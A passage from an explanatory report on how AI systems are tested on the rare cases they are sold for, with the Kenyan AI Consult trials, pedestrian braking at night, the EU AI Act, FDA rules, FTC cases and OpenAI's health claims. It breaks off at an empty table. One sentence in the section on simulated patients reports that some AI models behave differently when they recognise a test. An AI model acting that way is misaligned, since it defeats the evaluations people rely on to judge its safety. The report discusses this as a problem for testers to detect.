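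The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. The study's counts suggest a value closer to 0.6, which would make the 64 responses as informative as about six independent ones, though four vignettes are too few to estimate the correlation well. It also varies between models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two of these vignettes in all 16 variants, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of the 16 variants for asthma and 9 of the 16 for ketoacidosis. The variants showed that Claude Opus's advice was unstable, but added nothing to the result for GPT-5.2. Variants are therefore useful for checking whether irrelevant details change the advice, but a better estimate of the miss rate requires more patients.

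### Stand-ins for future disasters

A tester can estimate how a damage-mapping model will do in the next hurricane by withholding all data from a past hurricane from its developer, as Benson and Ecker did with whole disasters. The tester can likewise withhold all data from one hospital, or from a year later than the training data.

Holding out whole events leaves a small sample. If a model assesses 200,000 buildings in 10 held-out disasters, the test gives closer to 10 independent results than 200,000. An event also stops being a fair test once the developer has used it to fix the software, as Google did with the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. Past events also can't test how a model performs in an event larger than any on record. Developers can train a weather model without the most extreme years and see whether it predicts them. This tests whether the model can go beyond its training data,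 but not how far.

Engineers could simulate how the ground would shake in an earthquake larger than any recorded in a region, then feed the resulting phone signals to an alert system. Emergency services could run an exercise in which drone teams send damage images over a poor wireless connection, a problem Manzini and colleagues encountered in real hurricanes.

A simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought of. If they forget that phones fall off tables, the test will be too easy. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure, which deserves attention even if the scenario is a little unrealistic.

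### Patients who answer questions

A triage chatbot needs a different kind of imitation, because it may ask questions before giving advice. An actor can play a patient using a script that lists which facts to volunteer, which to give only if asked, and which the patient doesn't know. This would address one weakness in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test of the emergency vignettes. In 60% of the answers, the advice to seek urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. An actor could report a high ketone reading, and the tester could see what the chatbot said next.

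Scripts need checking too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 vignettes in patients' own words, a physician found that eight of the rewrites changed the content or the urgency. The team replaced all eight, including one that added that the patient had no laboratory results. The physician had not seen the chatbots' answers, a sensible precaution against adjusting a script to suit the result.

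Even a good actor playing a patient isn't really frightened or short of breath, and may describe symptoms more clearly than a real patient would. A language model can play the patient at much lower cost, but it may invent details or answer more helpfully than a sick person would. Before relying on simulated conversations, testers should compare some of them with real ones.

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, according to earlier research that Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite. A message that allows no follow-up questions and only one of four letters as an answer is easy to recognise as a test. Testing through the product's ordinary interface, with messages like those its users send, is safer. If a chatbot does much better in staged conversations than in real ones, it may have recognised the staged ones as tests, although real patients also behave differently from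 actors.

### Silent trials and the Nairobi clinics

In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Testers can then compare its decisions with those of the staff on the same cases without putting anyone at risk. They still have to wait for enough target cases, and they learn nothing about how staff would respond to the alerts. Testers also face an ethical problem if the system detects a danger that the staff have missed.

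All of this arose at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, which it calls a "safety net" for them. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red response. A red response appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but may overrule. The target cases are visits in which the officer is about to make a serious mistake.

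*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown.

Comparison with the silent group showed Penda that many clinicians weren't acting on the alerts, which it could not have learned by running the software silently everywhere. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though clinicians in the AI group could see the alerts. The software was often too slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Penda made the software faster, coached staff and showed them how they compared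 with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

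These are good results, but several weaknesses make the true effect uncertain. Physicians who reviewed the same notes often disagreed about whether there had been an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. They judged only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

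The reductions were larger among visits with at least one red alert, which are closer to the target cases, at 31.5% for diagnostic errors and 18% for treatment errors. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid red alerts. The share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%, so the visits that still had red alerts may have differed from those in the silent group. Korom and colleagues also saw no clear trend in the effect from mild to serious cases.

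The random sample made it possible to estimate what AI Consult missed. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits where its last response on the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of those where it was green. Errors were therefore more common after a red response, but still common after a green one. A review of red alerts alone could not have shown this, because it measures precision but not sensitivity.

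The most serious cases were too few for that calculation. Two patients whose cases Penda reviewed had died, one in each group, and AI Consult had raised red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the silent group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. Two deaths can't establish how often the tool would save a life, but they show why a silent trial of an emergency tool needs a rule for when someone must look at the alerts.

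### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients had answered. A second study at Penda focused on patients' health. PATH (2025), the non-profit organisation that sponsored the trial, announced it in March 2025, before any patients had enrolled. Its stated aims included reducing missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits.

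*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the results of a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

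The researchers expected 2% of patients to have a treatment failure and planned the trial to detect a fall to 1%. They increased the sample by half to allow for clustering, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With about 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only about 0.006 between those patients' results is enough to require that increase.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction of the result probably changed because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with a useful benefit,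 no effect or slight harm.

In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians who used AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Another review, of 1,000 red alerts, rated 92% of the AI's responses as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the better decisions in its headline and states below it that patient outcomes did not change significantly. Both statements are accurate, but a buyer who reads only the headline might expect healthier patients.

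The trial provides the least evidence about emergencies. It excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral when they arrived. This was reasonable because participants had to give written consent, but it means the trial did not measure how AI Consult performs in those cases. Among the patients it did analyse, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

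Individual cases can't provide the missing evidence. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her identify a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. A safety net should catch patients like this one, but nobody knows how many similar infants the tool has missed.

The trial also had practical problems common in experiments with AI. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas, and a settings error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. Both would tend to hide a real benefit. The results apply to GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice, though clinicians might not act on it.

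### Counting failures after release

Once a product has many users, its maker can study events too rare for a trial, but a count of failures is not enough. The maker also needs to know how many users had the event, which can't be learned from the number of downloads. Suppose users report that one triage app missed 30 heart attacks and a rival missed 10. If 600 people having heart attacks used the first app and 50 used the second, the first app missed 5% of heart attacks and the second missed 20%.

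Complaints are also a poor way to find the cases the app missed, because people may die or never learn that it was wrong. A health service could instead identify every patient admitted with a heart attack and check what the app had told those who used it.

Self-driving cars show how easily people misread this kind of data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses reports that companies have filed in California on how often a test car's automated driving was disengaged. A company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements, even if its software is no better. A federal crash database does not adjust for how far each company's cars have driven, and it may contain several reports of the same crash.

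Comparing rates per mile helps, but Lin and colleagues argue that a comparison between human drivers and driverless cars is valid only if it also accounts for factors such as location and road type. They cite one such comparison, involving Waymo's driverless taxis and based on 7.14 million miles of travel, and point out that showing a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Because the company usually has the best data on its own product and an interest in the result, they want it to be open about its methods and, where feasible, to let others repeat the analysis.

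Lin and colleagues propose to prevent such misreadings with an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It would serve roughly the same purpose in monitoring as the five-step plan does in testing.

### Pedestrian braking in the dark

Monitoring can also reveal that a test has been leaving out the most important cases. This happened at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by car insurers. In 2019 it began rating automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, in which sensors detect people in front of the car and software brakes if the driver doesn't. The institute tested these systems only in daylight, although about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths occur at night. By 2022, half of the systems it tested were earning its highest rating, "superior".

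*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (IIHS, 2022) describes a study of real crashes that the institute published in February 2022. Streetsblog USA (2022) gives further results by lighting and speed.

| Conditions | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|
| All conditions | 27% |
| Daylight | 32% |
| Night, lit roads | 33% |
| Night, unlit roads | None |
| Speed limit above 50 mph | None |

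The 27% benefit was real and valuable, but the figure alone didn't show that there was no measurable benefit on dark roads. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*.

According to its abstract, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* looked at models on which the braking system was optional, and compared crash rates per year of insurance for cars with and without it. As a second check, it compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system could not affect. This helps to allow for differences in how the owners drive. If people who bought the system simply drove less, they would have fewer crashes of both types.

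The institute then built a test for the missing cases, described in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). A car drives towards a dummy that is either crossing the road or moving along its edge, in surroundings no brighter than under a full moon. Testers drive at 12 and 25 mph when the dummy is crossing and at 25 and 37 mph when it is moving along the edge. They do five runs for each condition and test high and low beams separately.

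Of the first 23 vehicles rated, 19 had earned one of the two highest ratings in daylight, but only 11 did so at night, including four rated "superior". Another four vehicles earned no credit because they hit the dummy in several scenarios after slowing little or not at all. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed with both its low and high beams.

Even this test had some gaps. Three of the 23 vehicles used only radar, which doesn't need light, so the institute reasonably calculated their night ratings from their daylight performance, but did not measure them in the dark. The fastest runs were well below 50 mph, so the test did not cover the fast roads where the crash study had found no benefit. Five runs with the same car and dummy also can't be treated as five independent emergencies.

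The institute gave manufacturers a reason to seek a good night rating by tying it to its top award, Top Safety Pick+. From 2023, a car needed one of the two highest night ratings to win. In 2024, the institute merged the day and night tests into one. By March 2026, the award required the best rating in the merged test and the braking system as standard equipment, and 45 vehicles had qualified (IIHS, 2026). A merged rating is simpler for buyers, but it does not separately show how well a car brakes at night.

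Separate tests by AAA, an American motoring organisation, suggest that the systems now perform much better at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that they avoided none of the night-time collisions in AAA's 2019 tests and 60% in 2025. The institute's new test may have contributed, but better sensors and the prospect of stricter federal rules could also explain the improvement. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) notes that night performance still varies significantly between models.

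Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) emphasises that the systems in the same AAA tests failed about 40% of the time after dark. AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear. The clothing helped some systems but made others fail to detect the dummy at all, so systems may need a separate test for people wearing it.

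A test with dummies can't establish that the technology is "significantly reducing crashes" at night, although AASHTO Journal concludes this from the 60%. IIHS (2025) says it is not yet known how much better cars with good pedestrian ratings do in real traffic than cars with poor ones. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the 2022 crash study with newer cars and again report unlit roads separately.

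## What do law and regulators require sellers to show?

In 2024, American regulators adopted a safety standard that will require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight. Few AI products face such a specific rule. Under most laws, the evidence a seller needs depends on what the seller says the product is for, so more modest claims usually require less evidence.

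### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act turns some broad ethical principles into binding duties for "high-risk" systems, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. These duties do not apply yet. Three of the Act's articles matter most for target cases:

- Article 10 covers data. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must also take account of the particular setting in which people will use it.
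- Article 13 covers the instructions for use. They must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level and the measures used in the instructions (European Commission's *Article 15*).

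The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials, so these duties extend to the advertised cases. The maker of Emergency Companion, the invented app tested on 5,000 minor complaints, would struggle to argue that its data were representative of the chest pain cases it advertises. Article 9 also requires providers to test a system before sale against measures and thresholds defined in advance, which should stop them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

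A provider could follow these articles and still learn little about how its system handles emergencies. If 4% of a service's callers have emergencies, a representative test of 1,000 calls contains only 40 of them, and Article 10 sets no minimum number. The Act also sets no specific level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the level should suit the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of suitable benchmarks.

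Article 13 also requires results by group of people, not by type of case, so a provider could report equal results for men and women without revealing that its tool misses half of all emergencies. If the provider knew about the missed emergencies, it would have to disclose them as a circumstance that affects accuracy, but it might not know if it had never scored emergencies separately.

### Which systems are covered, and when

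The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The National Law Review gives law enforcement as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of Annex I products.

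| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside body's assessment | High-risk from August 2028 |
| Police tools for judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend | High-risk from December 2027 |
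| Facial recognition that identifies people at a distance | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Weather models and image detectors for newsrooms | Generally outside the high-risk rules |
| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act |

How the Act treats a system can therefore depend more on who buys it than on the software itself. A detector of AI-made images is probably high-risk if its maker sells it to police for assessing evidence, but not if the customer is a newspaper. The Act does not cover a model that maps bombed buildings if only an army uses it. These articles do not require makers of weather models to report how their models perform on record heat.

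Some systems are hard to classify. A triage app may also be a medical device, which would put it on both lists, with different starting dates. A damage-mapping model might count as high-risk if it determines where rescue teams go first, but probably not if it only produces a map. The Commission's guidelines on classifying systems were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

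A provider can also avoid the duties by concluding that its system, although listed in Annex III, performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Systems already on sale before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

For medical devices, an older law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, partly fills the gap until 2028. It forbids advertising that suggests uses outside the intended purpose for which the device was assessed. If Emergency Companion were a medical device assessed only for minor complaints, the picture of a man clutching his chest could break that rule today, whatever its terms of service say.

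### Evidence and intended use at the FDA

The US FDA also starts from intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the evidence the agency expects depends on that intention. The most common route to market requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale with the same intended use. Showing equivalence can require little new clinical testing.

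The rules are much more precise for some products. One federal regulation covers software that triages medical images, for example by moving a suspected stroke to the top of a radiologist's list. It requires the test set to contain enough cases from each important subgroup, including patients with related diseases, for the maker to report separate results and confidence intervals. If Article 10 of the Act set the same requirement, 40 emergencies would not be enough.

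The FDA's guidance on AI is broader but does not bind companies, because it only describes the agency's current thinking. A draft from January 2025 recommends testing on data that reflect the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups. Another document lets makers get planned model updates authorised in advance.

These requirements apply only if the product counts as a device. A 2016 law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for its advice themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in ways that favour makers. Some wearables that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products, and the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

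A chatbot that advises patients can't use the exemption for software that advises professionals, so whether it is regulated as a medical device depends mostly on its intended use. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA can look past such disclaimers, as it did with Whoop's blood pressure feature. Until the agency does so for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI doesn't have to submit any evidence of how the chatbot handles emergencies.

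Since 2025, another federal rule has required suppliers of certified health record software, such as Epic, to give users information on the intended use, uses to avoid and measured performance of the predictive models they supply. Suppliers can mark some fields, including those on external tests, as unavailable. A hospital can then see that a test is missing, but the rule does not oblige anyone to run it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

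### Workado's text detector

For products outside these systems, the main American safeguard is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A company must already have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim. Three recent cases show how this rule applies to AI.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) adds that the training material was academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, although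 Workado had advertised that it also included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

Testing found that the detector correctly identified about 53% of non-academic texts written by AI and missed about 47 of every 100. The FTC's announcement called this the accuracy on "general-purpose content", but the more detailed document refers only to AI-written text. The figure doesn't measure how often the detector flagged human writing as AI-written, so it can't show whether the tool did better than chance.

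The complaint alleged that Workado lacked reliable evidence for its 98% claim and, separately, that its detector did badly on the texts its customers cared about. The lack of evidence alone would have been enough for a case. In this respect, American advertising law is quite strict about unmeasured performance, but only once a company has made a claim.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. Under the proposed terms, it also had to post a description of that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The order also covers detectors of AI-made images and video. It does not require Workado to test its detector on marketing copy if the company stops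 advertising the detector's accuracy.

### Evolv's school scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to find weapons. When the FTC brought its case in November 2024, more than 800 American schools had the scanners. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely promised they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student.

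School officials responded by making the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. This almost certainly means that half of the people without weapons set it off, rather than that half of the alarms were false, because so few students carry weapons that nearly every alarm at a school is false. The complaint alleges that Evolv could not keep both of its promises at once, though it may have been able to keep either one at some setting.

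Evolv advertised its scanners partly for finding knives, so these were failures on target cases. The public documents describe particular misses but do not give the share of knives that the scanners caught. A school superintendent told the BBC that the system "truly, truly does not find knives", while Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. Neither statement can replace a published detection rate for each type of weapon.

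Evolv also advertised a report by a sports security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and remove negative findings from the report. Buyers should ask for outside evidence, but a buyer who asked Evolv for it would have received this report.

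Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order of 5 December 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence. The order defines such evidence as objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. It also covers claims made "by implication", including through a product's name or a picture. Under such a rule, the maker of Emergency Companion would need evidence about heart attacks before it could use the picture of the man clutching his chest.

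The order also let certain schools cancel their contracts, but it gave them no refunds. A 2021 Supreme Court decision prevents the FTC from using this type of lawsuit to recover money for past deception, and one commissioner thought even the right to cancel went too far. That right did not extend to schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days. This exclusion seems too generous to Evolv, because a pilot quickly reveals false alarms but will probably include no real attempt to bring in a weapon.

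For the same reason, Evolv's (2025) announcement that 92% of eligible customers kept their contracts is weak evidence that the scanners detect weapons. Schools see the false alarms every morning but seldom learn about the knives that got through. They may also have kept the scanners as a deterrent or because they had no replacement ready.

### IntelliVision's facial recognition

IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as among the most accurate on the market, with "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The article adds that results from NIST, the federal standards agency, undercut the company's claims.

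Most of the complaint concerns ordinary overclaiming or differences between groups of people. A smaller part comes closest to the problem of target cases. IntelliVision had promised that a photograph or video could not fool its anti-spoofing technology, which is meant to catch impostors. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate support for this claim, which leaves open how often an impostor would succeed.

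The final order of January 2025 prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy, its performance across groups or its resistance to spoofing. A violation can carry a civil penalty of up to $51,744, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*.

### Whether the orders will last

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled a different AI order, against the writing assistant Rytr, under a White House plan that calls for a review of all the agency's final orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first such cancellation. The reasoning does little to weaken the other three orders, because Rytr's offence was supplying a tool that people could use to write fake reviews, and the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

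Later events support this. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision* lists the order against that company as in force. Ferguson, who backed the Evolv case in full, has since become the FTC's chairman. Only the court could lift the Evolv order. In August 2026, the agency finalised settlements worth $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC (2026)).

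In 2026, the FTC asked for comments on its newest proposal, a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. In the proposal, the agency says that implied promises about a system's suitability for a task can deceive people, but it does not ask for tests on particular kinds of case.

### When a seller can stay silent

Three advertisements for the invented triage tool show how far American advertising law reaches. In the first, the seller claims that the tool "catches 95% of heart attacks", although nobody has tested this. Making that claim without evidence is unlawful, even if the figure turns out to be right. In the second, the seller puts the true figure of "96% accurate" beside a picture of a man clutching his chest. The FTC would have to argue that the picture turns an overall score into a claim about heart attacks, which seems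 a strong argument after Evolv. In the third, the seller offers to "help you think about your symptoms" and gives no figures, so it has almost nothing to prove.

Even for the first advertisement, it is unclear how much evidence would be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. A company with 20 heart attacks in its test set could call its evidence competent, and no rule requires 59 or 299.

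A statement can be legally deceptive if it leaves out a fact that would change its meaning. Silence can also be unfair without being deceptive. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC found that a company had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, because it knew that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors and had not properly warned farmers, and the possible injuries were so serious. That decision should worry a company that knows its triage tool misses half of all emergencies, but a company that has never checked has much less to fear, which gives it a bad incentive not to check.

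| Rules | Do they require tests on the advertised cases? | Can a seller say nothing about those cases? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, in effect, from 2027 or 2028, but with no minimum number | No, if it knows of a weakness; less clear if it has not measured |
| FDA rules for image triage software | Yes, with separate results for important subgroups | Not to the regulator |
| US disclosure rule for health record software | No | It could mark some test results as unavailable |
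| FTC Act | Only if the seller makes a claim about them | Usually, unless the silence misleads or hides a serious known danger |

In the United States, only the last of these applies to weather models, newsroom detectors and many chatbots. Their developers can publish documentation voluntarily, but none of these rules requires them to report results on the target cases.

Lawsuits by injured people may put some pressure on sellers to test their products. In November 2026, four students in Maryland sued Omnilert, a maker of AI gun detection software, along with county and school officials. Armed police had responded after the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, as Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*. If the students win, makers of such software will have a financial reason to measure false alarms in real schools,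 which no regulator currently requires. A court would find it harder to decide a case about a missed gun, because without the product the school might have had no detector at all.

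## What should developers disclose, and what do they disclose now?

Where the law lets a seller say nothing about its target cases, buyers depend on what the seller chooses to publish. Developers already have several formats for reporting results separately for different kinds of case, but those results usually appear in a technical document, away from the promotion.

### Model cards, operating conditions and checklists

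In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with every model, listing its intended uses, the uses the developer rules out, the test data and the results for separate groups. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that when the detector labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Developers can also use the format to report results by condition, such as lighting, so a triage tool's card could report results for emergencies separately, but only if the developer thinks to include them. In 2024, Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that developers filled in the section on training far more often than the sections on limitations and evaluation.

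Makers of automated vehicles declare an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. When California first allowed Mercedes-Benz to sell its Drive Pilot system in 2023, the permit covered certain motorways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph. Lin and colleagues argue that such conditions are part of the claim rather than a qualification added afterwards. A car can also enforce these conditions by keeping the system off in the dark. A chatbot can't exclude emergencies this way, because it would first have to recognise them, and its ability to do so is in doubt.

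Medical researchers use reporting checklists such as STARD-AI (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI (2024), for prediction models. Under the original STARD checklist, researchers were already supposed to report how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, which would reveal whether a system had been tested only on textbook strokes. Under TRIPOD+AI, they should report results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. But these checklists apply to journal articles, not brochures, and researchers often don't follow them fully. When Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 articles on machine-learning models against the original TRIPOD list, the median article reported only 39% of the items.

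### How a stated limit changed DNA software

Software for interpreting DNA mixtures is a better precedent, because an outside body publicly stated the limits of the evidence for it. Forensic laboratories use the software when a sample, perhaps from the grip of a gun, contains DNA from several people. It compares the probability of the measured DNA if the suspect contributed with the probability if a stranger contributed instead. Its target cases, the ones developers promoted it for, were mixtures too complicated for analysts to interpret by hand.

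In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the published tests of the software. It concluded that the evidence was sufficient to establish the software's validity for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, as long as the sample contained enough DNA for the method. It wanted more tests for more complex mixtures.

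Developers disputed parts of the report, but they also produced data. In 2018, Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues, including developers of the program STRmix, published a paper subtitled "A multi laboratory response to PCAST" (the council's initials). It pooled tests by 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures with three to six contributors. A general warning that complex mixtures are difficult would probably not have led developers to produce this data, because it would not have identified which tests were missing.

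The new data did not settle the dispute. In a Michigan gun case, STRmix attributed about 7% of a three-person mixture to the defendant, well below the council's 20% limit. A federal judge excluded the evidence in 2019, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. In a draft review the same year, NIST concluded that outsiders still had too little public data to judge how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was. It therefore matters who ran the tests and whether others can examine them. It also matters that the council set the limit, because a developer might have set a more generous one.

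### OpenAI's health claims in 2026

OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's handling of urgent cases more directly in June 2026 than it had in January. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put "recognizing when urgent care may be needed" first in a list of improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users. OpenAI had asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing these answers with those of several models. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags, or failed to refer people to care, less often than the physicians who wrote answers or older models.

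This is a demanding standard for comparison, and missed red flags are the right failure to count. But the main text gives no rate, and readers would also need to know how many of the conversations were emergencies. Suppose that physicians, one older model and GPT-5.5 Instant each wrote a third of the responses, and that 2% of the conversations were emergencies. GPT-5.5 Instant would then have answered about 23 emergencies. Even if it had recognised them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

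The most striking number in OpenAI's announcement is a 71% fall, over two months, in the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem. This is a relative fall, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rate. The figure also doesn't measure how often the chatbot misses emergencies. A chatbot can miss one without stating anything false, for example by advising a patient with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* described this as a 71% drop in "incorrect health statements", although OpenAI had counted responses flagged for possible problems.

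OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduces a feature that connects medical records to the chatbot. The July page repeats the claim of "meaningful gains" in recognising urgent cases, again without a figure in the text, and adds that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals. The same caveat applies to every medical product and every doctor, so it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the chatbot's advice about chest pain.

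At the launch, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health product, described the models' reasoning as "better than clinician level". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records*, which credits The Verge, the company's health lead, Karan Singhal, said he would "temper" that claim, though individual studies pointed that way. Singhal's version is more accurate. The June comparison supports a claim about written answers to representative questions, but it does not show that ChatGPT is better than a clinician who can examine the patient, or better in emergencies specifically.

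OpenAI publishes many more numbers in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The table shows health scores from *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and are adjusted so that longer answers don't earn extra points.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
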